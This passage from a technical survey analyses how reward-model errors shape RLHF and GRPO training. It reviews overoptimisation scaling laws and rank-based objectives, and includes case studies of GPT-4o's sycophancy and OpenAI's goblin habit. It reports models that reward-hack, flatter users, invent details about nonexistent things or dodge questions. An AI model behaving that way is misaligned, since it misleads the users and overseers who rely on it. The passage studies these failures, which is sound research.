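| A mediocre but likely answer has a low score | Beneficial | The policy no longer gets stuck on it |

An erroneous score below the average can be benign, but it does harm if the answer is actually the best one. An answer's low initial probability also limits the effect of errors in its score, but this protection weakens as training continues. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on a set of unlikely answers change the policy by at most $\epsilon$ up to time $T$ if the set's initial probability is below a limit proportional to $\epsilon\, e^{-10B^2T}$, where $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector. With $B = 1$, errors of one point and a permitted change of 1%,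 the limit is about one in a million at $T = 1$ and four in a hundred billion at $T = 2$.

This classification does not match the distinction between order errors and size errors. A reward model that scrambles the order of all below-average answers makes many order errors but does little harm to policy training. The beneficial error can also be an order error, since it may move a mediocre answer to the bottom of the list.

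### Stalling on mediocre answers

The last row of the table rests on Shang and colleagues' main theorem. In one of their simulations, the best answer has a true reward of 1 and an initial probability of 5%, a mediocre answer has a true reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and three bad answers with a true reward of −1 share the remaining 45%. The average reward is 0, so the best answer has a pull of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the mediocre one has a pull of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Training on the true reward therefore makes the best answer less likely at first. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8 and the best answer is so rare that hardly any gradient remains.

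If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1, the average reward falls to −0.9. The best answer is then the only one with a positive advantage, so its probability rises from the start.

If the best answer's initial probability is $p$, the theorem shows that approaching the best reward takes time of at least order $p^{-14/13}$ with the true reward and at most order $p^{-1}$ with the erroneous reward. The difference between these times grows without limit as $p$ shrinks, but their guaranteed ratio grows slowly. Making the best answer a thousand times rarer raises that ratio by a factor of only 1.7.

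The result also depends on the answers' features. If the mediocre and best answers have opposed features, the delay is longer and the policy may never reach the best answer. If their features are similar, progress towards one helps the other, so underrating the mediocre answer can be harmful.

The theory assumes a linear softmax policy (the feature-vector model above), exact gradients instead of samples, and a single prompt, and it leaves out the KL penalty. Shang and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained with GRPO on prompts that imposed two constraints, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point per constraint, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at the outset, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach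 both. But the all-or-nothing reward worked in only about half of the runs. In the others the model learned neither constraint, because withholding partial credit helps only if the policy samples enough fully correct answers. With some other pairs of constraints, partial credit taught both and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Ranking accuracy treats all these errors alike. Shang and colleagues' *harm-aware accuracy* forgives a wrong ranking if every rejected answer scores below the policy's own average on that prompt, $\bar V(x)$, which they estimate from ten samples:

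$$\mathrm{HAcc} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{\mathcal{S}} \mathbb{1}\Big[\max_k r(x,y_k^-) < \max\big\{r(x,y^+),\, \bar V(x)\big\}\Big].$$

A reward model that scores the preferred answer 0.2 and the rejected one 0.5 fails the ordinary test of whether the preferred answer scores higher. It passes this test if the policy's answers average 0.8, because both answers score below that average and neither would gain probability.

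The measure was tested by training four small language models with each of 13 reward models. Training used RLOO, a policy-gradient method whose baseline is the average score of the other answers sampled for the same prompt. A separate reward model stood in for the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward rose from 0.14 to 0.29 for Llama 3.2 3B and from −0.11 to about 0.4 for Llama 3.2 1B. It barely changed for OLMo 2 1B (−0.21 to −0.19) and stayed at 0.34 for Qwen3 1.7B. A variant that gave more weight to answers the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help.

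Harm-aware accuracy can still miss large differences in how a reward model affects training. Of the 13 reward models, internlm2-1_8b-reward produced the largest gain for OLMo, 0.28, but it lowered Llama 3.2 1B's true reward by 1.95. A GPT judge preferred the trained Llama's answers to the original's on only 0.9% of prompts. Yet the reward model's harm-aware accuracy was almost the same for the two policies, 85.4% and 85.0%. The measure counts wrong rankings on a fixed set of answers, so it could not reveal an error that the policy would reach during training.

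### Low variance and slow learning

Even with a perfectly accurate reward model, a policy learns slowly if its likely answers all score almost the same, because their advantages are then close to zero. Razin and colleagues measure this spread with the *reward variance*, the average squared advantage over the policy's own answers. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times as long.

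In one set of experiments, Pythia-2.8B was trained with RLOO on five learned reward models and one artificial one. The learned models ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly, with reward variances between 0.31 and 0.63. The artificial model ranked every pair correctly but had a reward variance of 0.11, and the true reward rose much more slowly with it than with the less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned models worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

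After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. A measure combining variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models and vary with the set-up. With a smaller policy fine-tuned on different data, the correlation was 0.26 for variance and 0.29 for the combined measure.

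High variance in a reward model's scores speeds up the policy's movement toward whatever answers score highly. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B with GRPO on four public reward models. Training with the highest-variance model, RM-Gemma-2B, raised that model's score by 0.48 but the true reward by only 0.08. Training with the lowest-variance model, GRM-Gemma-2-2B, raised its score by 0.30 and the true reward by 0.13. GRM-Gemma-2-2B was also more accurate on the policy's answers (70% against 64%).

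### What GRPO's standardisation keeps and removes

Razin and colleagues built their artificial reward model by multiplying the true scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. RLOO uses these shrunken scores directly, so those prompts contribute almost nothing to the update. GRPO would undo the change because it divides each score's deviation from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. For example, four answers that score 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as answers that score 0, 1, 2 and 3.

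Magnifying small score gaps helps if they reflect real differences in quality. If the four answers are equally good and the gaps come from a slight preference for length, GRPO trains the policy towards longer answers as strongly as it would towards much better ones. Replacing the scores with ranks would have the same effect. The length preference is magnified most when the answers otherwise score alike, since real differences in quality would increase the standard deviation and reduce the effect of length.

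Unlike ranks, GRPO's advantages depend on the relative spacing of the scores. If the top score in the second group were 10 instead of 3, the advantages would be −0.82, −0.57, −0.32 and 1.70, and the update would discourage the second-best answer instead of encouraging it. No advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in a group of $G$ answers, or 1.73 in a group of four. This limits the influence of a greatly inflated score, but such a score also shrinks the differences among the other answers' advantages towards zero.

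Dividing by the spread of a group's scores leaves two problems. If all the answers score the same, their advantages are zero. If a worse answer scores higher than a better one, the update favours the worse one. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found both problems in machine translation rewards. Language models that graded translations one at a time often gave the top mark to several of very different quality. On difficult passages, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored an expert's translation above a weak model's in 51% of pairs when it graded them separately, with ties counted as failures. This rose to 89% when it saw the candidates together.

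Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt contributes. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work this out for rewards that are simply right or wrong. If $k$ of $G$ answers are right, the update equals

$$\sigma\,(\bar s_{+} - \bar s_{-}), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average log-probability gradients of the right and wrong answers. Without the division, the factor would be $\sigma^2$. A group with one right answer in eight then has 44% of the weight of an evenly split group, and the division raises this to 66%. On the solve rates of some 215,000 maths problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division raises the share of the training signal from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

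Standardising rewards within each group gives extra weight to lopsided groups, which matters if the reward is wrong. When a faulty checker passes one bad answer in a group of eight and fails the rest, that answer's advantage is 2.65, whereas a passing answer in an evenly split group gets 1. However, training can reinforce a bad answer that fools the checker only if the policy produces one. If the policy does so 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no example. Standardisation therefore corrects for low reward variance when scores are compressed, but not when high-scoring answers are rare.

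### The objective that GRPO implies

These changes affect where training ends as well as its speed. For right-or-wrong rewards, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) and Bay and Yearick both give the implied objective in large groups as $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ rather than $p$, where $p$ is the success rate on a prompt. Under this objective, a gain from 1% to 2% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%.

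Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, consider general scores and look for the policy at which training would settle, ignoring clipping. With GRPO's original penalty, such a policy satisfies

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1 - \bar A(y)/\beta},$$

where $\bar A(y)$ is the answer's average advantage in groups sampled from that same policy. This replaces the exponential weight of the usual RLHF solution.

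When a prompt has two possible answers and groups are very large, GRPO gives the higher-scoring answer an average advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is that answer's probability, regardless of the gap between the scores. If the reference policy agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time and agreement scores higher by any amount, GRPO with β = 1 settles at 67% agreement. With the same β, the usual formula gives 20.2% for a gap of 0.01 and 40% for a gap of one point. At β = 0.04, the default in a widely used software library when Vojnovic and Yun wrote, GRPO settles at 99.9% agreement.

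With groups of two, GRPO's advantages are always 1 and −1 unless the scores tie. Vojnovic and Yun point out that GRPO then depends only on which answer scores higher. This makes it a ranking method at that group size, but in larger groups the advantages also depend on the relative sizes of the gaps between scores.

### When policy gradients amplify a bias

A policy gradient makes a biased behaviour more common only if the policy already produces it and the answers that show it score above the policy's current average. That average rises during training, so a behaviour can become more common at first and less common later.

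Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, give an example in which the good behaviour gains first. Their policy earns one point for a correct answer and another for an easier goal such as brevity. A careful approach is correct 91% of the time and earns 1.01 points on average, while a careless one is correct 10% of the time and earns 1.10. The policy starts with a 45% chance of the careful approach, 5% of the careless one and 50% of a response that earns nothing. The starting average is 0.51, so plain policy gradient reinforces the careful approach over seven times as strongly as the careless one, and it soon becomes more common. As the average nears 1.01, the careful approach loses its advantage over that average and the careless one takes over.

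In this example, GRPO gives the same result whether or not it divides by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues prove that, with exact average updates and no KL penalty, GRPO converges to the careless approach from any starting policy. The same happened when they trained Qwen3-4B on the sum of a correctness reward and a brevity reward. The model solved 22% of problems within four attempts, compared with 58% when only correct answers could earn the brevity bonus.

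The bias in this example is a lead of 0.09 points, and a low starting rate only delays its effect. Using only the order of the scores would not prevent that effect either, because the proof covers groups of two, where GRPO already uses only the order.

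## Amplification in experiments and in deployed models

To see whether a bias grows during training, researchers need a measure of quality that is better than the proxy reward and isn't used in the training. Human judgements would work, but tracking quality throughout training would require a great many of them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a large reward model instead of people.

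### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for the true reward and called it the *gold* reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

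The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ be the distance from the starting policy. For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues computed the divergence as $\log N - (N-1)/N$. The gain in gold score, $R$, followed two different curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. (Gao and colleagues write α and β, but their β is not the KL weight.) A larger $a$ means a faster initial gain, and a larger $b$ means the gain erodes sooner. The second formula is inaccurate very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

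Setting the derivatives to zero gives a peak for best-of-N at $d = a/(2b)$, with a gain of $a^2/(4b)$, and a peak for reinforcement learning at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, with a gain of $b\,e^{a/b-1}$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, for example, best-of-N peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples. The gain falls to zero at $d = 5$, twice the peak distance, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion samples. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each step starts from the policy that the last one produced.

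Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to $N = 1{,}000$ and then tested it with $N$ up to 60,000, so the curve beyond 1,000 was a prediction. Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, $a$ was nearly the same for every size of reward model while $b$ fell smoothly as size increased, which makes the gold score peak later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

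Not every error in a proxy can make the gold score fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and true reward is also normally distributed, then each extra point of proxy score brings on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of true reward, where $R$ now stands for the true reward itself. With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. The gain is disappointing but never negative. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data, such as much longer ones.

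Comparing the proxies with the gold model cannot reveal an error that the gold model shares with them. If the raters who trained the gold model liked flattery, it gives flattering answers higher scores. The experiment therefore measures the errors that a reward model adds when it learns from labels, but not the raters' own biases. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

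Best-of-N ignores the size of the gaps between reward scores, so the fall in gold score in their best-of-N results must have come from errors in the order of the scores. Replacing scores with ranks would not correct those errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement learning curve to methods that have no separate reward model.

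### What later experiments confirm and revise

The rise and fall also appears when performance is measured against known answers instead of a reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applied best-of-N to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. With several reward models, performance improved as $N$ grew and then declined.

Amplification also appears when a rubric replaces the learned reward model. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on medical questions. GPT-4o mini, a cheap language model, supplied the reward by checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, graded the policy's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o mini on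 the same answers climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600. GRPO's standardisation of scores did not prevent these declines.

Yang and colleagues point out that a judge that always scores too high by the same amount would shift its own curve up but could not make the other judge's curve fall. They concede that the stronger judge could also have errors that change as the policy changes.

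However, true reward does not always fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four possible outcomes as selection becomes stricter: true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) concludes that an imperfect proxy does not always lead to the same pattern, and that the outcome depends on how the proxy's error relates to the behaviours that optimisation favours.

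#### The amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model answers as independent draws from a normal distribution of true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that a policy's gain satisfies

$$\text{gain} \;\leq\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

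where $K$ is the KL divergence from the reference policy, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term in the braces reproduces the early part of Gao and colleagues' curve, where the gain grows with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. The second is a ceiling set by the data. Once $K$ exceeds it, further optimisation cannot raise the bound, because the comparisons contain too little information about which answers are best. Ten times as many comparisons raise the useful KL divergence by only about $\log 10 \approx 2.3$.

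Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A line in $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better for the larger proxies. The trend persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels.

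The researchers drew 8,192 answers per prompt from a fixed model and either picked the best one or reweighted them all by the exponential formula, without training any policies. With that many answers, best-of-N can reach a KL divergence of at most about 8, while reinforcement learning often reaches much higher values.

#### A plateau instead of a fall

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, did train policies, and their results revise the picture. They trained two small models, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, with the policy-gradient method RLOO. Each policy learned from a reward model built on either Qwen or Llama, in all four combinations, with a KL weight of 0.005. For the true reward, they averaged two 8-billion-parameter reward models. They put all scores on a common scale and calculated the share of the proxy gain that the gold score did not match:

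$$1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold score}}{\text{gain in proxy score}}.$$

After 600 steps this share was between 41% and 66%, but the gold score levelled off instead of collapsing and ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. In one run the unmatched share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end, because the proxy score kept rising after the gold score had stopped.

Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues left out of most of their runs. When Gao and colleagues did include it, the penalty acted like early stopping. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty kept the policy from moving as far. The two findings are consistent if the penalty stops the policy near the peak gold score, but direct evidence for this is limited. When Wang and colleagues cut the KL weight to 0.001, the gold score ended 0.067 below its peak,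 a larger drop than with heavier penalties but still within the range of their standard runs.

Training the reward models on more data again reduced the problem. In best-of-64 selection, the unmatched share fell from 42% with 5,000 training pairs to 17% with 80,000.

#### Repeated rounds of feedback

Developers can also collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds should add $b\,d \log k$ to the final gold score, if $a$ and $b$ stay constant and distances add across rounds. By this formula, going from one round to two raises the score as much as going from two to four.

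Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of reward-model training and policy optimisation with a 410-million-parameter policy, smaller reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round. For most variants the gains diminished after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Fresh labels correct a reward model's mistakes about new answers, but they do not correct a bias in the raters.

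### Which behaviours grow

The overoptimisation curves show that something goes wrong, but not what. To find the behaviours involved, Wang and colleagues gave their policies two tests, one with 300 factual questions and the other with questions about roughly 300 nonexistent things, such as studies, laws, novels and towns.

| Policy | Reward model | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
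|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Before training | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

The two reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons (both 79.8%), but the policies trained on them developed opposite faults. Policies trained on the Qwen reward model invented details nearly every time, while those trained on the Llama reward model often avoided answering, typically by explaining how to look the answer up. Before the policies were trained, the Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty. The Llama reward model showed no preference either way on the untrained Qwen policy's answers. It clearly favoured evasion only on the answers this policy gave after training, so checking the starting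 model's answers would not have revealed the problem.

Sycophancy did not grow. The policies' tendency to adopt a user's wrong suggestion changed by no more than 9 percentage points. Both reward models gave answers that followed the wrong suggestion about the same score as answers that did not, although the gold score for the former was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. This error was large, but training responds to differences in the proxy score, and there was almost no difference here. An error of this kind leaves an undesirable behaviour uncorrected without making it more common.

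Reinforcement learning also produced habits that best-of-N selection did not. With the Qwen policy and reward model, formatting such as lists accounted for 35% of the unmatched gain by step 600, but for none of it in best-of-N. Wang and colleagues also counted formatting in three series of openly published models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. From supervised fine-tuning to the preference stage, its prevalence rose by 24 percentage points in Tülu 3, 23 in OLMo 2 and 15 in OLMo 3. It stayed flat in the final stage, which used verifiable rewards. Part of the earlier increase may reflect what raters wanted, since people often like formatting too.

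### The sign test

If training follows differences in score, a reward model that favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others should push the policy in opposite directions. Best-of-N allows a direct test. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than $y$. Shapira and colleagues prove that selection changes the average of any behaviour $g$ by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\; U^{N-1}\big).$$

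This has the same form as their result for the RLHF objective, with a power of the answer's rank in place of the exponential of its score. Suppose 20% of answers endorse a user's mistake, the rest correct it, and every endorsement outscores every correction. Best-of-4 then returns an endorsement 59% of the time, and best-of-16 returns one 97% of the time, whether the lead is a hundredth of a point or ten points. If every correction outscores every endorsement, best-of-4 returns an endorsement about once in 600 tries.

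Shapira and colleagues divided their factual prompts into those where endorsing answers had the higher average score and those where correcting answers did. These averages came from answers that one model wrote under instructions to agree or to be accurate. A different model, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3, then answered the same prompts without such instructions, and the reward model picked the best of $N$ answers. As $N$ grew, agreement became more common on the first group of prompts and less common on the second.

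A few very high-scoring answers could have reversed the direction that the averages predicted, so this outcome was not guaranteed. However, the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the answers. The test therefore confirms how amplification works but does not show how much sycophancy RLHF produces in practice.

For evidence from actual training, Shapira and colleagues compared the fine-tuned Llama with a version that other developers had trained further with PPO. The PPO version agreed with users' mistakes more often over the full set of prompts. The theory does not obviously predict this result, because the reward models they examined favoured correction on most prompts. Large increases in agreement on the remaining prompts could have outweighed smaller decreases elsewhere, or the reward used in the PPO run could have favoured agreement more strongly. Comparing one pair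 of models cannot distinguish these explanations.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished releasing in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

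OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, and the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback in ChatGPT. OpenAI says that such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the update's combined changes weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI has not published the weights, but a hypothetical example shows how a modest change in them could have a large effect. Suppose the primary signal scores correction 1 point above agreement, and user feedback scores agreement 2 points above correction. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, correction leads by 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, agreement leads by 0.2. If the reference policy agrees 20% of the time and β = 0.1, the ideal policy would agree 0.5% of the time with the first weights and 65% with the second. The new weights would have created an order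 error by placing agreement above correction, so ranking answers by their combined score would not have helped.

OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial appeared to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. The trial's measures included thumbs-up ratings, so it shared some of the bias of the new reward signal.

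The cause remains uncertain. The update also included changes to memory and more recent data, and OpenAI wrote in what it called an early assessment that each change may have played a part. It reported no tests that removed one change at a time, and no rates of sycophancy before and after the update. Unlike in the laboratory experiments, where the reward stays fixed as optimisation increases, the reward itself changed here, and nobody outside the company can say how much of the shift came from the new mix of signals and how much from optimising heavily for it. The feedback signal conflicted with OpenAI's written guidelines, which discourage sycophancy, but it may have reflected accurately what users liked.

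### The goblin habit

A year later, OpenAI described a much narrower symptom. Its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These mentions became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced them to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose.

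The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT's traffic. Its instructions, which asked for playful language, could explain some of this. To look for another cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers containing these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

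This comparison holds the task constant, so it is stronger evidence than the traffic figures. But answers that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Deleting the word and rescoring the answer would have separated the effect of the word from that of the playfulness. OpenAI also reports the share of datasets that showed an advantage but not the size of the advantage, so the published figures don't show how often mentioning a goblin raised a worse answer above a better one. Among answers of similar quality, even a slight bonus would be enough to put the one with the goblin first, whether training uses ranks or scores.

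OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit of mentioning creatures spread. As these mentions increased in training samples with the instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. The habit may have spread through the network's shared parameters, which carry an update made in one setting into others. OpenAI also describes a route through data, in which developers reuse some of the answers that a model writes during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If those answers mention goblins, later training teaches the habit directly, without a reward. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and further investigation found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

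In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, and goblin mentions dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered mentions of them out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in its Codex instructions not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* noted that this instruction appeared twice.

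The increase in GPT-5.5 fits the explanation that reused data passed on the habit, but OpenAI has not measured how much the data and reinforcement learning each contributed. If much of the increase came from the data, changing how reinforcement learning uses scores would not have removed the habit from a model that had already learned it from examples.

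## The case for using order instead of score

Reward models learn which of two answers people prefer, but most policy-gradient training also uses how far apart the models' scores are. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) calls this a mismatch and proposes training on the order of the scores alone. The case for doing so is that the order of learned scores is more reliable than the gaps between them, that an objective using only the order is unaffected by distortions of scale, and that ranks limit the influence of any one extreme score.

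### Reliability of order and gaps

Given enough data, random label noise shrinks the gaps between scores but leaves their order intact, which supports the first claim. Choi and colleagues argue more generally that comparisons teach a reward model which answer is better, not how good each one is. They infer this from how reward models are trained rather than measuring it. They are right about absolute quality, but GRPO already removes the overall level of a prompt's scores by subtracting the group mean. Using ranks also discards the relative spacing of the scores.

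Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores is the log-odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other, so it indicates how far to trust the order. A gap of 3.0 means that raters agree with the order 95% of the time, and a gap of 0.01 means 50.25%. Evenly spaced ranks treat these two cases alike. Choi and colleagues consider it an advantage that ranks amplify small but reliable differences, but if the gaps are accurate, the smallest differences are the least reliable.

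Defenders of ranks can reply that gaps have this meaning only if the Bradley-Terry model fits and the reward model is *calibrated*, meaning that raters choose the favoured answer in about 80% of the pairs for which it predicts 80%. Calibration is hard to check for any particular pair because, as Whitfill and Slocum (2025) note in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, preference datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two answers. A test therefore has to pool many pairs with similar predictions, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. A reward model that is calibrated on the test pairs may also be miscalibrated on the answers that a policy learns to write during training.

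*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) plots scores against ranks for 100 answers to each of ten prompts. The scores were unevenly spaced, and the pattern differed between prompts. The paper calls this miscalibration, but uses the word for any difference between a score and a rank. A reward model whose score gaps matched raters' choices perfectly could produce the same plot. The evidence that gaps are less reliable than order is therefore mostly indirect. The order can also be wrong, for instance when the reward model averages over raters who disagree.

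### Invariance to increasing transformations

The second claim is a theorem. Balashankar and colleagues replace an answer's score with the share of the reference policy's answers that it beats, counting ties as half:

$$C(x,y) = P_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,z) < r(x,y)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,z) = r(x,y)\big].$$

This is the answer's percentile among the reference policy's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average percentile of a policy's answers is its win rate against the reference policy, with the reward model as judge. Let $m$ be any strictly increasing function. Then $m(r(x,z)) < m(r(x,y))$ exactly when $r(x,z) < r(x,y)$, so replacing every score $r$ with $m(r)$ leaves every percentile unchanged. For example, doubling the scores, cubing them or squeezing them into a narrow range makes no difference. Using percentiles also removes the uneven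 shrinkage that label noise causes, which no single value of β could correct.

The theorem covers distortions that depend only on the score, not a bonus for lists or flattery, which can change the order of answers that are close in quality. A small bias of this kind changes the order more often when a ranking method compares more answers. Suppose the true rewards of four answers are evenly spaced from 0 to 3. A bonus of 0.5 for any one of them changes no ranks. If 16 answers cover the same range, they are 0.2 apart, and the same bonus can lift an answer above two better ones.

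Percentiles also have to be estimated. Balashankar and colleagues drew 100 answers per prompt from the reference policy. By their error bound, this puts every estimated percentile within 0.14 of the true one with 95% probability. An answer that beats all 100 gets the maximum of 1, however much better it is. As training improves the policy, more of its answers get this maximum, and the estimate can no longer be used to rank them against each other.

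### A limit on extreme scores

Choi and colleagues assign advantages by rank. The best of $G$ answers gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced in between:

$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4\,(\text{rank}_i - 1)}{G-1}.$$

In the earlier example of four answers that score 0, 1, 2 and 10, the inflated top score makes GRPO discourage the second-best answer. Using ranks instead gives the answers advantages of −2, −0.67, 0.67 and 2, so training encourages the second-best one.

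Because no rank advantage exceeds 2, Choi and colleagues can bound the size of the update regardless of the number of answers in the group, $G$. For GRPO, they prove a bound that grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log G}$, assuming that the standardised scores have light tails. Going from 8 answers to 64 raises this bound by only about 41%. Ranks therefore make a larger difference when compared with an algorithm that uses raw scores, such as RLOO, which has no such limit.

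The limit also applies to the win-rate objective. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{C/\beta}$ and renormalises. The percentile C lies between 0 and 1, so training can raise the odds of one answer against another by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. This maximum is about 2.7 at β = 1 but about 22,000 at β = 0.1, so the limit is much looser at the small values of β that practitioners use.

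Ranks limit the size of a score's influence but don't change its direction. The answer that scored 10 still gets the highest advantage, even if it is actually the worst of the four. Ranks also discard the information that an answer is far better than the others when that is true.

### Amplification by order alone

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, and it still amplifies bias. For an answer to be selected, the other $N-1$ draws must all score lower. If there are no ties, the probability of returning answer $y$ is

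$$\pi_N(y \mid x) = N\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,U(y)^{N-1},$$

where $U(y)$ is again the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than $y$. Shapira and colleagues derive their covariance theorem for best-of-N from this distribution.

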